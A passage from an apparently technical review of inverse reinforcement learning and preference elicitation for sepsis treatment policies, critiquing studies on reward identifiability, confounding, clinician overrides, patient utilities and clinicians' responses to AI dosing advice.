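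A change in conditions might help where more records of the same kind would not. If doctors start vasopressin in 90% of patients once supplies return, the shortage was probably the reason. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a related result for choices that follow a formula like the one above. The reward cannot be identified from behaviour in one setting, even if that behaviour is known perfectly, but it can be identified up to a constant if the same reward guides behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. Two hospitals might provide different environments, but their doctors may also differ in habits and values, so the reward might not be the same.

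Many rewards can fit even when doctors have no habits or shortages to contend with. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a reward giving every action the same score makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any record. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyses along with other changes of this kind:

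$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The function $\Phi$ can be any score for a patient's condition, such as one that rises as lactate falls. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the stay, the added terms cancel over the whole stay except for the score at the start. No treatment can change the starting score, so the best policy stays the same. We therefore cannot tell from doctors' choices whether they value a lower lactate in itself or only as a step towards survival.

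*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this ambiguity is harmless if every candidate reward leads to the same best policy. The ambiguity matters when a hospital treats the inferred reward as a description of what its doctors value, or uses it to choose treatments in new conditions.

### A reward for vasopressor doses

Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, asked what clinicians are trying to achieve when they give vasopressors. They used the records of 17,898 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, with 46 measurements, four-hour time steps and five dose levels. They first trained a network to imitate the clinicians. Starting from that policy, they searched for a reward that scored the clinicians' care above the alternatives, and computed the best policy for that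 reward.

In patients held out of training, the resulting policy chose the clinicians' dose level 79% of the time, compared with 39% and 36% for two earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning and 20% for random choice. But the imitation network had already reached 80%, so the reward did not improve the predictions. The comparison also omits the simple rule of never giving a vasopressor. In the hospitals used to test the AI Clinician, that rule would have matched the clinicians' choices about 83% of the time, and it might do nearly as well here.

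The team was mainly interested in what the reward showed. It penalised giving no vasopressor to patients with low blood pressure, a fast heart rate or few platelets, and favoured a high dose for them. Clinical experts found these patterns sensible. However, vasopressors do not treat a low platelet count, which is a sign of severe sepsis. The reward probably favours the drug in patients with few platelets because severely ill patients tend to receive it. This pattern describes when doctors use vasopressors, but not what they hope to gain from them or what harm they would accept.

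Other sepsis studies depend heavily on the researchers' own choices. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) used data from 14,012 patients to infer a reward based on several weighted indicators of illness. They chose the candidate indicators from diagnostic guidelines and an analysis of what predicted death. Depending on which indicators they included, the learned policy's estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for clinicians. The policies also recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than clinicians gave. If the inferred reward were the clinicians' own and they pursued it almost optimally, the best policy for it should look much more like their treatment.

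In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) tried to remove poor decisions before inferring the final reward. They inferred an initial reward from the treatment of 6,224 patients with sepsis, discarded the half whose treatment departed most from it, and inferred the reward again from the rest. In-hospital mortality did not differ significantly between the discarded and retained patients (p = 0.51). They argue that death is only one outcome and that the discarded care may have been worse in other ways. They also acknowledge that clinicians may not share a clear consensus.

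In the 25 sepsis states with the highest reward after this step, patients were breathing pure oxygen on average. Doctors give pure oxygen when the lungs are failing, so it is unlikely to be anyone's goal. The method fits a reward that makes the recorded courses of illness likely, so it can assign a high reward to a condition that is common but not desirable. The way the team filled in missing measurements may also have contributed.

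*Smart Imitator*, by Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), drops the assumption that clinicians are nearly optimal. The team wrote rules to identify clearly bad decisions in 19,711 courses of sepsis treatment, then trained good, mediocre and bad policies and looked for a reward that ranks them in that order. This lets the method learn from mistakes, but much of the value judgment now lies in the rules for identifying them. The team acknowledges that several rewards could explain the same behaviour and that their method finds only one.

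### Hidden severity changes the inferred values

Confounding distorts inferred goals as well as estimated treatment effects. In the earlier invented case, the drug saved lives, but in records that omit severity it looks deadly, and doctors seem to give it to a random half of patients and a safe option to the rest. If an algorithm infers a reward from these records that can penalise only death, the best-fitting penalty is zero, which would imply that the doctors do not care whether patients live.

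With severity recorded, the same choices (treating 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones) suggest something quite different. Let $w$ be the penalty for a death and $b$ the burden of the drug. The drug cuts the risk of death by 10 percentage points in severe patients and 2 points in mild ones, so with $\tau = 1$ the doctors' choices imply

$$0.10\,w - b = \ln 4, \qquad 0.02\,w - b = -\ln 4$$

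The solution is $w \approx 34.7$ and $b \approx 2.1$. The doctors behave as if the drug's burden were as bad as a 6-percentage-point increase in the risk of death. This estimate could still be wrong, because it assumes the doctors know the drug's true effects. If they wrongly think it does nothing for mild patients, the algorithm will attribute part of that error to a dislike of the drug's burden.

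Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to measure how much information the records may lack. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but nobody records blood pressure. Standard methods conclude that B is better and that doctors err a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues assume instead that the doctors are right. They first fit an ordinary reward, then find the smallest patient-specific adjustments $z_n$ that make the recorded choices look close to optimal:

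$$\min_{z} \sum_n \lVert z_n \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{n,t} d\big(a_{nt},\, \pi_\theta(z_n, x_{nt})\big) \le \zeta$$

Here $x_{nt}$ is the recorded part of the patient's condition, $d$ measures how far the clinicians' choice is from the model's, and $\zeta$ is the mismatch they will tolerate. Large adjustments are a sign that researchers should collect better data or use methods that allow for hidden confounding, but they do not show what information is missing. If two doctors treat identical patients differently out of habit, the method will also attribute the difference to missing information, because it assumes that both had good reasons.

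Some factors missing from the dataset are unknown even to the doctor. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats these separately from missing factors that the expert knows about. For example, a doctor can see mottled skin and act on it even if the dataset doesn't include it. A faulty infusion pump, however, could change both the dose and the patient's blood pressure without anyone noticing, so the resulting change in dose isn't evidence of the doctor's goals.

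### Comparing whole hospital stays

Another approach is to learn a reward from comparisons between patients' courses of treatment. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that someone prefers course $i$ to course $j$, using their returns $R_i$ and $R_j$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}$$

If one stay has a return of 3 and another 1.5, the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first about 82% of the time. This prediction depends only on the difference between the returns, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward until the predicted preferences match the recorded ones.

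In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) obtained such comparisons without asking anyone to compare patients. They used a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to score each of 25,370 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV from 1 to 5 based on its discharge summary.

| Score | Course of the stay |
|---|---|
| 1 | Death after a sudden or rapid decline that treatment might have changed |
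| 2 | Death after a long or expected decline |
| 3 | Survival with severe lasting problems, or close to death |
| 4 | Survival with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survival with good recovery |

When two stays are compared, the one with the higher score counts as preferred. The language model also gave each summary a relevance rating from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed about sepsis treatment. The weight of each comparison is the gap in scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. With ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, a comparison between scores of 5 and 2 has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16, and one between 5 and 4 has a weight of 0.72.

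Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries using the same definitions. The language model matched a clinician's score exactly 72% of the time, and two clinicians matched each other 74% of the time, so the model seems to apply the definitions about as consistently as doctors do. This comparison does not test the definitions, which determine the preferences. The doctors who wrote the summaries also knew how each stay had ended, and may have described the same treatment more favourably when the patient recovered.

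Tan and colleagues trained a network to turn these scores for whole stays into a reward for each four-hour step, then used conservative Q-learning to choose among the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The policy varied treatment with severity more than clinicians did. It favoured minimal treatment for less ill patients, and moderate fluid with selective use of vasopressors for sicker ones.

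The step-by-step reward depends on the dose as well as the patient's condition, which reintroduces confounding. Sicker patients get more treatment and lower scores, so the network may learn to treat high doses as the cause of the low scores. It did penalise higher doses of both treatments for less ill patients, though some of those penalties may be justified.

### Testing the reward from summaries

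Tan and colleagues calculated how far each patient's doses were from those the policy recommended and tested whether patients with larger differences did worse, adjusting for age, existing illness and several measures of severity. The table shows the change associated with each standard deviation of distance. They did not estimate the policy's value because, they argued, values are not comparable between policies trained on different rewards. However, they could have compared the policies on one shared outcome, such as survival.

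| Outcome | Policy from summaries | Policy from survival alone | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of death in hospital | 1.62 times as high | 1.65 times as high | No clear change |
| Days alive without organ support in the first week | 0.84 fewer | 0.62 fewer | 0.21 more |
| Time until shock resolved | 7.8 hours longer | 5.1 hours longer | 4.2 hours shorter |
| Fluid per four-hour step | 61 mL more | 18 mL more | 15 mL more |

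Tan and colleagues conclude that the new reward does as well as the others on mortality and better on recovery. They describe the random policy's results as weak or inconsistent, but its 4.2 hours is more than half the main policy's result. A random policy doesn't use any information about patients, so the measure must reflect something other than good advice.

This is probably because patients who need no treatment are further from the random policy and also recover sooner. With five dose levels from 0 to 4, a random recommendation is on average 2 levels away from no treatment but only 1.2 levels away from a medium dose. A policy that often recommends low doses will likewise be closest to patients who needed little treatment. Two of the recovery measures are also partly defined by treatment, because a patient on a vasopressor cannot count as free of organ support or as having recovered from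 shock.

After the team retrained the policies at a second hospital, in Amsterdam, the policy from summaries again had the strongest associations with recovery among 4,404 patients. But patients further from the random policy now had higher odds of death, by a factor of about 1.27, so the problem remained. Tan and colleagues checked that the reward reflected the scores by shuffling the scores among patients, and the reward's correlations with outcomes almost disappeared. They acknowledge that confounding may remain and that the reward may inherit biases from the notes or the language model, and they call for silent evaluation before use.

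### Overrides and clinical skill

When a hospital uses a system that recommends treatments, clinicians' responses to it become another source of information about their preferences. A doctor who rejects a recommendation and orders something else has, in effect, compared the two. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, warn that some overrides reflect a lack of skill or confidence. In their example, a primary-care clinician agrees that a heart-failure drug is appropriate but has never started a patient on it, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A system that treated this override as evidence against the drug could stop recommending a good treatment.

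They sort overrides into five types:

| Reason for the override | What the system should update |
|---|---|
| The clinician knows something that is not in the record | The description of the patient |
| The clinician has the same information but disagrees | The reward |
| Time, staffing or tools get in the way | Nothing |
| A local protocol requires something else | The description of the setting |
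| The clinician lacks the skill or confidence | The estimate of the clinician's capability |

They then extend the Bradley-Terry model so that more capable clinicians have more influence:

$$P(a' \succ r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\kappa)\,[R(a') - R(r)]}}, \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$$

Here $r$ is the recommended treatment, $a'$ is the clinician's alternative, and $\kappa$ is the clinician's capability on a scale from 0 to 1. Training also multiplies each response by $\beta$, so when the two options start out equal, a clinician's influence on the result is proportional to $\beta^2$.

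Suppose 35 clinicians with a capability of 0.2 reject the drug and 15 with a capability of 0.9 accept it. With $\beta_0 = 0.5$ and $\beta_1 = 1$, the 15 outweigh the 35 ($15 \times 1.4^2 = 29.4$ against $35 \times 0.7^2 = 17.2$). If $\beta_0$ is 2 instead, the 35 outweigh the 15 (169 against 126). The advice can therefore depend on the values someone chooses for $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$.

Estimating capability is harder still, because the system rates clinicians as more capable when the current reward predicts their choices well. An expert who is right to disagree with that reward may therefore look incompetent. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and propose checking the reward against patients' later outcomes, which they say requires methods for dealing with confounding. They also note that a system that stops recommending a treatment will receive no more overrides that could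 correct it.

The paper presents a framework but no data to test it. Its example figures are illustrative, and Singh and colleagues say they will report validation separately. The paper also concerns long-term illness, where clinicians respond to similar recommendations for months. In septic shock, a doctor may override advice within minutes and have no time to record why.

### What the records reveal about patients' wishes

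All these methods treat clinicians' behaviour as evidence of what they value, but clinicians also respond to workload, liability and local custom. A doctor may order treatment to avoid a complaint, or write a summary mainly for the next doctor. If a unit tends to continue treatment that its own staff would not want, as some staff in the Australian survey described, an algorithm trained on its records would learn that custom.

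A patient's wishes affect the records only when they change what the clinician does, and even then the reason may be missing. For example, when doctors stop norepinephrine because a patient has moved to comfort care, the algorithm may infer that the doctors do not mind low blood pressure. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a simulation study, classifies inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn experts' implicit preferences and separately lists methods that use patients' explicit preferences.

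Discharge summaries sometimes do record patients' decisions, but Tan and colleagues instructed the language model to count some of these against the outcome. A move to hospice or comfort care, or a decision against resuscitation with a plan not to escalate treatment, "strongly favors" a score of 3. This puts a patient who chose to go home to die in the same group as one who left hospital newly dependent on dialysis. The scale also ranks every survivor above everyone who died, even survivors with catastrophic and permanent brain damage, although many seriously ill patients describe some ways of surviving as worse than death. Tan and colleagues do not discuss this conflict.

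Singh and colleagues mention "patient preference" as a reason clinicians could select when they override advice, which would at least record that the patient had a view. However, their five types do not include a patient's refusal, and their reward depends on the patient's condition, the treatment and the payment contract, with no term for what the patient wants.

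## Asking people to weigh outcomes and using the answers

Researchers can also set the reward by asking people how they weigh survival against disability. The answers can change which policy is best, as with the two hypothetical policies at the start. Another hypothetical case shows how to find the point at which the best policy changes.

### Two best policies from one set of records

Suppose researchers learn two sepsis policies from the same records and know exactly what each would achieve.

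| Out of 100 patients | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Alive without severe disability | 49 | 52.8 |
| Alive with severe disability | 21 | 13.2 |
| Dead | 30 | 34 |

Policy A saves four more lives, but more of its survivors are severely disabled. Let $u$ be the utility of life with severe disability, with death at 0 and survival without severe disability at 1. The average utilities are

$$V_A = 0.49 + 0.21u, \qquad V_B = 0.528 + 0.132u, \qquad V_A - V_B = 0.078u - 0.038$$

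A is better if $u$ exceeds 0.038/0.078, or about 0.49. Rewarding survival alone sets $u$ to 1 and favors A, while rewarding only survival without severe disability sets it to 0 and favors B. More records would not help, because they contain no information about $u$.

One question could be enough to choose between A and B for one person. In a standard gamble, she chooses between certain life with severe disability and a hypothetical treatment that has a 49% chance of restoring her fully and otherwise kills her. If she prefers the certain disability, her utility for it is above 0.49 and A suits her better. The exact figure isn't needed, and choosing the wrong treatment does little harm when her utility is close to 0.49. Choosing B for people whose true utility is 0.52 loses the equivalent of about a quarter of one full recovery per 100 patients, compared with about 3.2 full recoveries if their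 utility is 0.9.

### Solving for every weight

Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, postpone the question. They compute the best treatment for every possible weight, then show the patient and doctor which range of weights favours each treatment. With two goals, the reward is

$$r_\delta(s,a) = (1-\delta)\,r_0(s,a) + \delta\,r_1(s,a)$$

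Here $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the second goal. In the invented case, if $r_0$ counts survival without severe disability and $r_1$ counts any survival, $\delta$ equals $u$.

At the last decision, the value of each treatment is a linear function of the weight $\delta$. The best treatment for a given weight has the highest line, so the advice changes where the highest line crosses another. The algorithm stores these crossing points and works backwards. For the previous decision, it fits a regression that predicts the value of each treatment, assuming the best choice afterwards. These values change linearly between neighbouring crossing points, so the fits at those points also give the fit for every weight between them. Unlike a search over a grid of weights, this method cannot miss a treatment that is best only in a narrow range.

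Lizotte and colleagues applied the algorithm to CATIE, an 18-month trial of drugs for schizophrenia. The trial assigned each patient's first drug at random. Patients who stopped it because it failed or had bad side effects could start a second drug, also assigned at random. This randomization makes confounding a much smaller concern than it is in hospital records. The two goals were to reduce symptoms and to limit weight gain, a common side effect. As a first drug, olanzapine was best for someone who cared only about symptoms, and ziprasidone was best for someone who cared only about weight gain. Two of the five drugs, quetiapine and perphenazine, were not best for any patient, regardless of how much importance the patient gave each goal.

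Such a map can also show which questions are unnecessary. When the team added quality of life as a third goal, the importance placed on avoiding weight gain usually determined the second drug for patients who had not tolerated their first. The relative importance of symptoms and quality of life made little difference, so a doctor could often skip asking about it. A similar map for OVISS, whose apparent benefit depended on its reward weights, would have shown where its advice changes.

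However, the weights are easy to misread because the meaning of even a seemingly neutral weight of 0.5 depends on the units. Lizotte and colleagues measured both goals in percentiles, so 0.5 meant that one percentile of symptoms was worth one percentile of body mass. If they had multiplied the body-mass score by 50, advice that changed at a weight of 0.5 would instead change at about 0.02, and a patient who put a slider in the middle would be giving almost all the weight to body mass.

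The paper gives no measure of uncertainty for the crossing points and reports no test of the display with patients or doctors. The computation can also grow exponentially with the number of decisions, which was manageable for two drug choices but would be a serious obstacle for 18 four-hour steps of sepsis care.

### Keeping moderate options

*Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support* (Lizotte and Laber, 2016) identifies two other weaknesses in the earlier method. The method assumes that a patient's weights never change, although experience of a drug may change them. It also discards compromises. Suppose one drug scores 9 for symptom relief and 1 for freedom from side effects, a second scores 1 and 9, and a third scores 4.9 on both. Whatever the weights, one of the first two has a weighted score of at least 5, so the third is never best, even though many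 patients might choose it.

Their alternative keeps every treatment that no other treatment beats on all the goals together, and lets patients choose again at the next decision. They also wanted to ignore differences too small to matter. Adding a treatment to the list can wrongly remove another from the advice if the rule is to drop any treatment when another is meaningfully better on one goal and not meaningfully worse on any. For example, suppose three treatments score (4.9, 4.9), (3, 5.2) and (1.8, 5.6) on two goals, and only differences above 0.5 are meaningful. The first eliminates the second and the second eliminates the third, but the first does not eliminate the third. The third is therefore dropped only when the second is on the list, even though the second is itself eliminated.

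They chose a stricter rule, which drops a treatment only if another is at least as good on every goal and meaningfully better on one. A separate warning marks treatments that gain a trivial amount on one goal but lose a lot on another. The table shows the results for the first drug choice of 1,460 CATIE patients.

| Rule for keeping a drug | Average number kept, out of five |
|---|---|
| Best for some fixed set of weights | 2.26 |
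| Not beaten on all goals together | 4.14 |
| Not meaningfully beaten, and no warning | 4.30 |
| Not meaningfully beaten, whatever the patient chooses later | 2.56 |

Lizotte and Laber consider more choice better when the rules are otherwise acceptable. But a system that keeps 4.3 out of five drugs gives a doctor little help. The longer list is useful mainly if it includes the expected result for each drug, which their method can provide.

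*Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012) had the same aim earlier. It recommends a set of treatments at each decision, excluding those that are inferior when judged by the competing outcomes. Policies A and B are each better on one outcome, so a rule of this kind would offer both. The calculation is harder with several decisions, because how good the first treatment is depends on which later options the patient takes.

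### Near-equivalent doses for sepsis

Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, applied the idea of a set of options to sepsis, but with survival as the only goal. They reasoned that several doses may offer almost the same chance of survival but differ in side effects or burden. The clinician or patient could then choose among them for reasons not included in the reward.

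An obvious approach would be to allow every dose whose value is within 5% of the best. However, small losses accumulate. If a clinician gives up 5% of the remaining value at each of 18 steps, only about 40% is left at the end. Tang and colleagues therefore assume that the clinician will always pick the worst dose in the set:

$$\pi(s) = \{a : Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge (1-\zeta)\,V^{*}(s)\}, \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r + \gamma \min_{a' \in \pi(s')} Q^{\pi}(s',a')\Big]$$

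Here $V^{*}(s)$ is the value of the best policy and $\zeta$ is the permitted loss. The algorithm first estimates $V^{*}$ with ordinary Q-learning. It then learns again, but uses the worst permitted action in the next state instead of the best action. If no action in that state is permitted, it uses the best one.

The team used data from 20,940 patients in MIMIC-III, with 750 states and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, excluding combinations that clinicians had rarely used in a state. With $\zeta$ at 0.05, half of the states had more than one acceptable action, and healthier states had more options than sicker ones. The estimated value was 8% lower than that of the single best policy under one doubly robust estimator and 3% lower under another. The mathematical guarantee does not apply here because it requires that rewards are never negative and that patients never return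 to an earlier state.

Some of the sets look doubtful. In some states, very high doses of both treatments counted as nearly equivalent to no treatment. An intensive-care doctor on the team helped interpret the results, and the paper suggests that these patients were so ill that neither choice made much difference. Confounding could also produce this pattern, for example if some untreated patients were receiving comfort care. The team did not test the sets with other clinicians or with patients.

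A set of treatments chosen by survival can also exclude the one a patient wants. In the invented case, 66% survive under B and 70% under A, so B is 5.7% worse in relative terms and falls just outside a 5% margin, even though everyone with a utility below 0.49 would prefer it. With Tang and colleagues' reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, B's value is 32 and A's is 40, which makes B 20% worse. Whether a treatment falls within the margin therefore depends partly on the score for death.

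### Questionnaires and past decisions

In *Incorporating Patient Preferences into Estimation of Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules*, Butler, Laber and colleagues (2018) estimate each patient's weights from a questionnaire. They treat the weights as a hidden trait and each answer as imperfect evidence of it, much as an exam answer is imperfect evidence of ability. The answers give a probability for each possible set of weights, and the rule uses these probabilities to choose a treatment.

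Suppose a patient's utility for severe disability is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability, and people answer in line with their values 80% of the time. One answer that favours avoiding disability lowers the estimate of her utility from 0.5 to 0.38, and the advice is B. If her second answer points the other way, the estimate returns to 0.5 and the advice changes to A, which is better by a tiny margin. Butler and colleagues prove that, with enough patients and questions, the rule approaches the one they would choose if they knew everyone's preferences. They illustrate the rule with data from CATIE but do not use it to treat anyone. A long questionnaire may be practical for people with a long-term illness, but few patients in septic shock could complete one.

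Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, use clinicians' past decisions instead of a questionnaire to estimate how they weighed the outcomes. They assume that clinicians try, imperfectly, to choose what is best for each patient. They then find the treatment rule that does best on the resulting combined outcome. Their example uses data from a study of bipolar depression. The approach resembles inverse reinforcement learning and has the same weakness, since a local habit or a drug shortage can look like a preference.

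### Asking only what could change the policy

When people compare whole courses of treatment, researchers can fit a reward to their answers with the Bradley-Terry model. Choosing the comparisons is difficult because experts have little time. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose them by looking for disagreements that affect the policy. For example, if earlier answers show that $u$ is between 0.6 and 0.9, further questions about $u$ would not change the policy, because every value in that range leads to A.

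The Sim-OPRL algorithm first uses the records to train several models of how patients respond to treatment. It also keeps several reward models that fit the answers so far. For each reward model, it computes the best policy, with a penalty for treatments whose effects are uncertain. It then simulates patients under these policies and finds the two simulated stays whose ranking differs most across the reward models. An expert says which stay is better, the algorithm refits the reward models, and the process repeats. The algorithm chooses the final policy using cautious estimates of both the patients' responses and the reward.

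Pace and colleagues tested Sim-OPRL in a sepsis simulator with 1,440 possible patient states and three treatments that are either on or off: antibiotics, vasopressors and a ventilator. To come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, Sim-OPRL needed 225 comparisons, while an earlier method that picks the most uncertain comparisons between recorded patients needed 642. At a minute per comparison, the expert's time would fall from nearly eleven hours to under four.

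The simulator answered these questions in place of an expert, using its own reward of 1 for survival and −1 for death. The algorithm needed 225 comparisons to recover a goal that a doctor could state in a sentence, partly because it had to learn which combinations of vital signs meant death. Real people would answer less consistently, and their goals would be more complicated. Patients and relatives would also struggle to compare two sequences of blood pressures and oxygen levels. Clinicians could compare them, but the reward would then reflect clinicians' values.

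The theory behind the method limits what questions can achieve. For a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, the number of comparisons grows as

$$N = O\!\left(\frac{\log(1/p)}{(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the accepted chance of failure and $\epsilon_T$ is the loss from imperfect knowledge of how patients respond. If the target is 20 points and $\epsilon_T$ rises from 10 to 15, the number of comparisons needed quadruples. As $\epsilon_T$ approaches 20, the number grows without limit, so better answers about values cannot make up for poor evidence about treatment.

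Later methods reduce the number of comparisons or the amount of computing needed. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use existing comparisons. They train the policy against a reward model that gives it the lowest score the answers plausibly allow, which avoids an uncertainty calculation that they consider impractical for large models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, generate additional simulated comparisons, label them with the current reward model and keep only the confident labels. This can make training more efficient, but the generated labels add no new information about what people value, and training on labels that are confident but wrong could spread the model's errors.

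*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) selects the pairs of recorded courses whose relative value is most uncertain. Suppose one candidate model values two courses at 80 and 60, and another values them at 50 and 70. The models rank the courses differently, so asking someone which course is better would help to choose between the models. If the second model's values were 60 and 40, both models would value the first course 20 points higher, and the answer would not help. The method performed well on simulated robot tasks after as few as ten comparisons. All three methods were developed for standard benchmarks of this kind, and it is not known how many comparisons they would need for sepsis.

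### When people weigh outcomes differently

Even if everyone reports their preferences accurately, those preferences may conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 people give life with severe disability a utility of 0.8 and the other 40 give it 0.1. The first group would choose A and the second would choose B.

A hospital that wants one policy for everyone could average the utilities, which gives 0.52 here, and choose A. But averaging gives people with extreme values a lot of influence. If five of the 40 consider severe disability much worse than death and give it a utility of −1, the average falls to 0.465 and the hospital would choose B for all 100. Averaging also assumes that the difference between death and full recovery matters equally to everyone, which can't be confirmed with a questionnaire. Defenders can answer that any common policy has to balance people's interests somehow, and that this assumption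 at least treats each person's life as equally important. A majority vote would avoid the problem of extreme values but ignore how strongly people feel.

A hospital could instead set a minimum survival rate and look for the best quality of life among the policies that meet it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{utility}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\pi}(\text{alive}) \ge m$$

People who disagree about utilities may still agree on such a minimum. But setting it is itself a judgment about how to trade survival against disability, and it creates an abrupt cutoff. If $m$ is 67%, policy B fails with 66%, and would fail even if all its survivors recovered fully. The records may also be too imprecise to distinguish 66% from 67%. With an effective sample size of 500, the 95% interval around B's survival rate extends about 4 points in each direction. A minimum is easier to defend as protection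 against a badly estimated utility, since hospitals record deaths much more reliably than disability. For that purpose, it should be low enough to exclude only policies that hardly anyone would accept.

The hospital could also keep both policies and use whichever suits the patient. If it knew everyone's values, the benefit over giving everyone A would be worth about 1.2 full recoveries per 100 patients. Most patients in septic shock cannot answer, though, and if a relative guesses wrong, the patient could get a policy with a higher risk of death. Suppose relatives identify the right policy 68% of the time, the accuracy that surrogates achieved in the experiments reviewed by Shalowitz and colleagues. The benefit then falls to about 0.35 full recoveries per 100 patients, and it stays positive as long as relatives are right more than about 55% of the time. Relatives may be less accurate about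 this kind of trade-off than about accepting or refusing treatment. A cautious hospital could use A by default and switch only when there is good evidence of the patient's wishes, such as an earlier written statement.

Finally, the hospital could use shared decision-making, in which the clinician explains the likely results of each option, the patient or family explains what matters to the patient, and they decide together. This allows for reasons that no utility captures, such as wanting to live until a grandchild is born. But a frightened relative may just agree with the doctor, whose own values would then determine the treatment without anyone noticing. Sepsis also leaves little time for discussion, and clinicians cannot consult the family about the norepinephrine dose every four hours.

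A learned policy could make the conversation more practical by letting the family choose a goal instead of individual doses. The family would compare policies A and B once, by how many people would die, live with severe disability or recover under each, and the chosen policy would then guide the doses. Staff would return to the question if the prognosis changed or the patient woke up. Showing every family the same figures would leave less room for a doctor to steer the choice, though the doctor's tone or recommendation could still influence it. The hospital would still have to choose a default policy for the hours before anyone could discuss the choice, when it does not know the patient's wishes.

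### Uncertain effects and disputed authority

Asking people about their preferences can supply a missing weight, but the weight is useful only if the estimated treatment effects are right. Suppose 25% of B's survivors are actually severely disabled, rather than the 20% in the original case. B would then leave 49.5% of patients alive without severe disability and 16.5% alive with it, and the threshold would fall from 0.49 to 0.11. Someone with a utility of 0.3 should now choose A, although her values have not changed. Asking her more questions about her preferences would not reveal the error. Researchers would need data on survivors' disability after discharge, which the main sepsis databases lack, and would still have to address confounding.

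People may also disagree about whose answer should count. Suppose a patient's written statement from two years ago implies a utility of 0.7, but her daughter says the patient has since changed her mind and would now put it at 0.2. If the hospital gives the statement weight $w$ and the daughter's account weight $1 - w$, the combined utility is $0.2 + 0.5w$, and A is better if $w$ is above about 0.57. Careful interviews might show whether the patient really did change her mind. If they do not, asking the daughter more precise questions about disability will not determine $w$, because $w$ expresses how much authority each account should have. The law or the hospital's rules may specify who decides, and the patient could have named that person herself before she fell ill.

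## Tests with clinicians and patients

A doctor would normally decide whether to follow, change or ignore a learned policy's advice, so the policy's effect depends on what the doctor does. Off-policy evaluation, however, assumes that doctors follow the policy exactly. Researchers have studied doctors' responses mainly with simulated patients or cases from old records. Trials in which software guides the treatment of real patients are much rarer, and the clearest results on dosing come from diabetes rather than sepsis.

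### How advice changes prescriptions

Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressors for patients described on a computer screen. Each doctor worked through 16 cases from a set of 24. Some cases included only the patient's details. Others also included what other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI system, or the AI suggestion with a short explanation listing the measurements that influenced it most.

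| Extra information | Average change in fluid (mL/hour) | Average change in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI suggestion | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

These changes are relative to the doses doctors chose for the same patients without extra information. They count increases and decreases alike, so chance differences between doctors probably account for part of each figure. Even so, the AI suggestions clearly influenced treatment. Over four hours, 90 mL an hour adds up to 360 mL of fluid.

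The explanations added no detectable influence. Doctors who said they found them useful were no more likely to follow the explained suggestions than doctors who did not, so a hospital cannot use a satisfaction survey to find out whether explanations affect treatment. Prescriptions varied less from doctor to doctor when the suggested dose was lower than usual, but more when it was higher.

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician with MIMIC-IV data and had 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud while treating four patients from the database. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to raise, lower or leave unchanged the fluid and the vasopressor. They treated the first patient without the AI's advice and the other three with it.

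Clinicians made the recommended choice for both treatments 42% of the time with advice and 33% of the time without it. They rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it included a chart of the measurements behind it, but their agreement with it hardly changed. Every clinician saw the plain advice first and the explanations later, so growing familiarity could also have raised the ratings.

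From the recordings, Sivaraman and colleagues identified four ways of using the advice.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions unaffected by advice | Advice partly accepted | Advice fully accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
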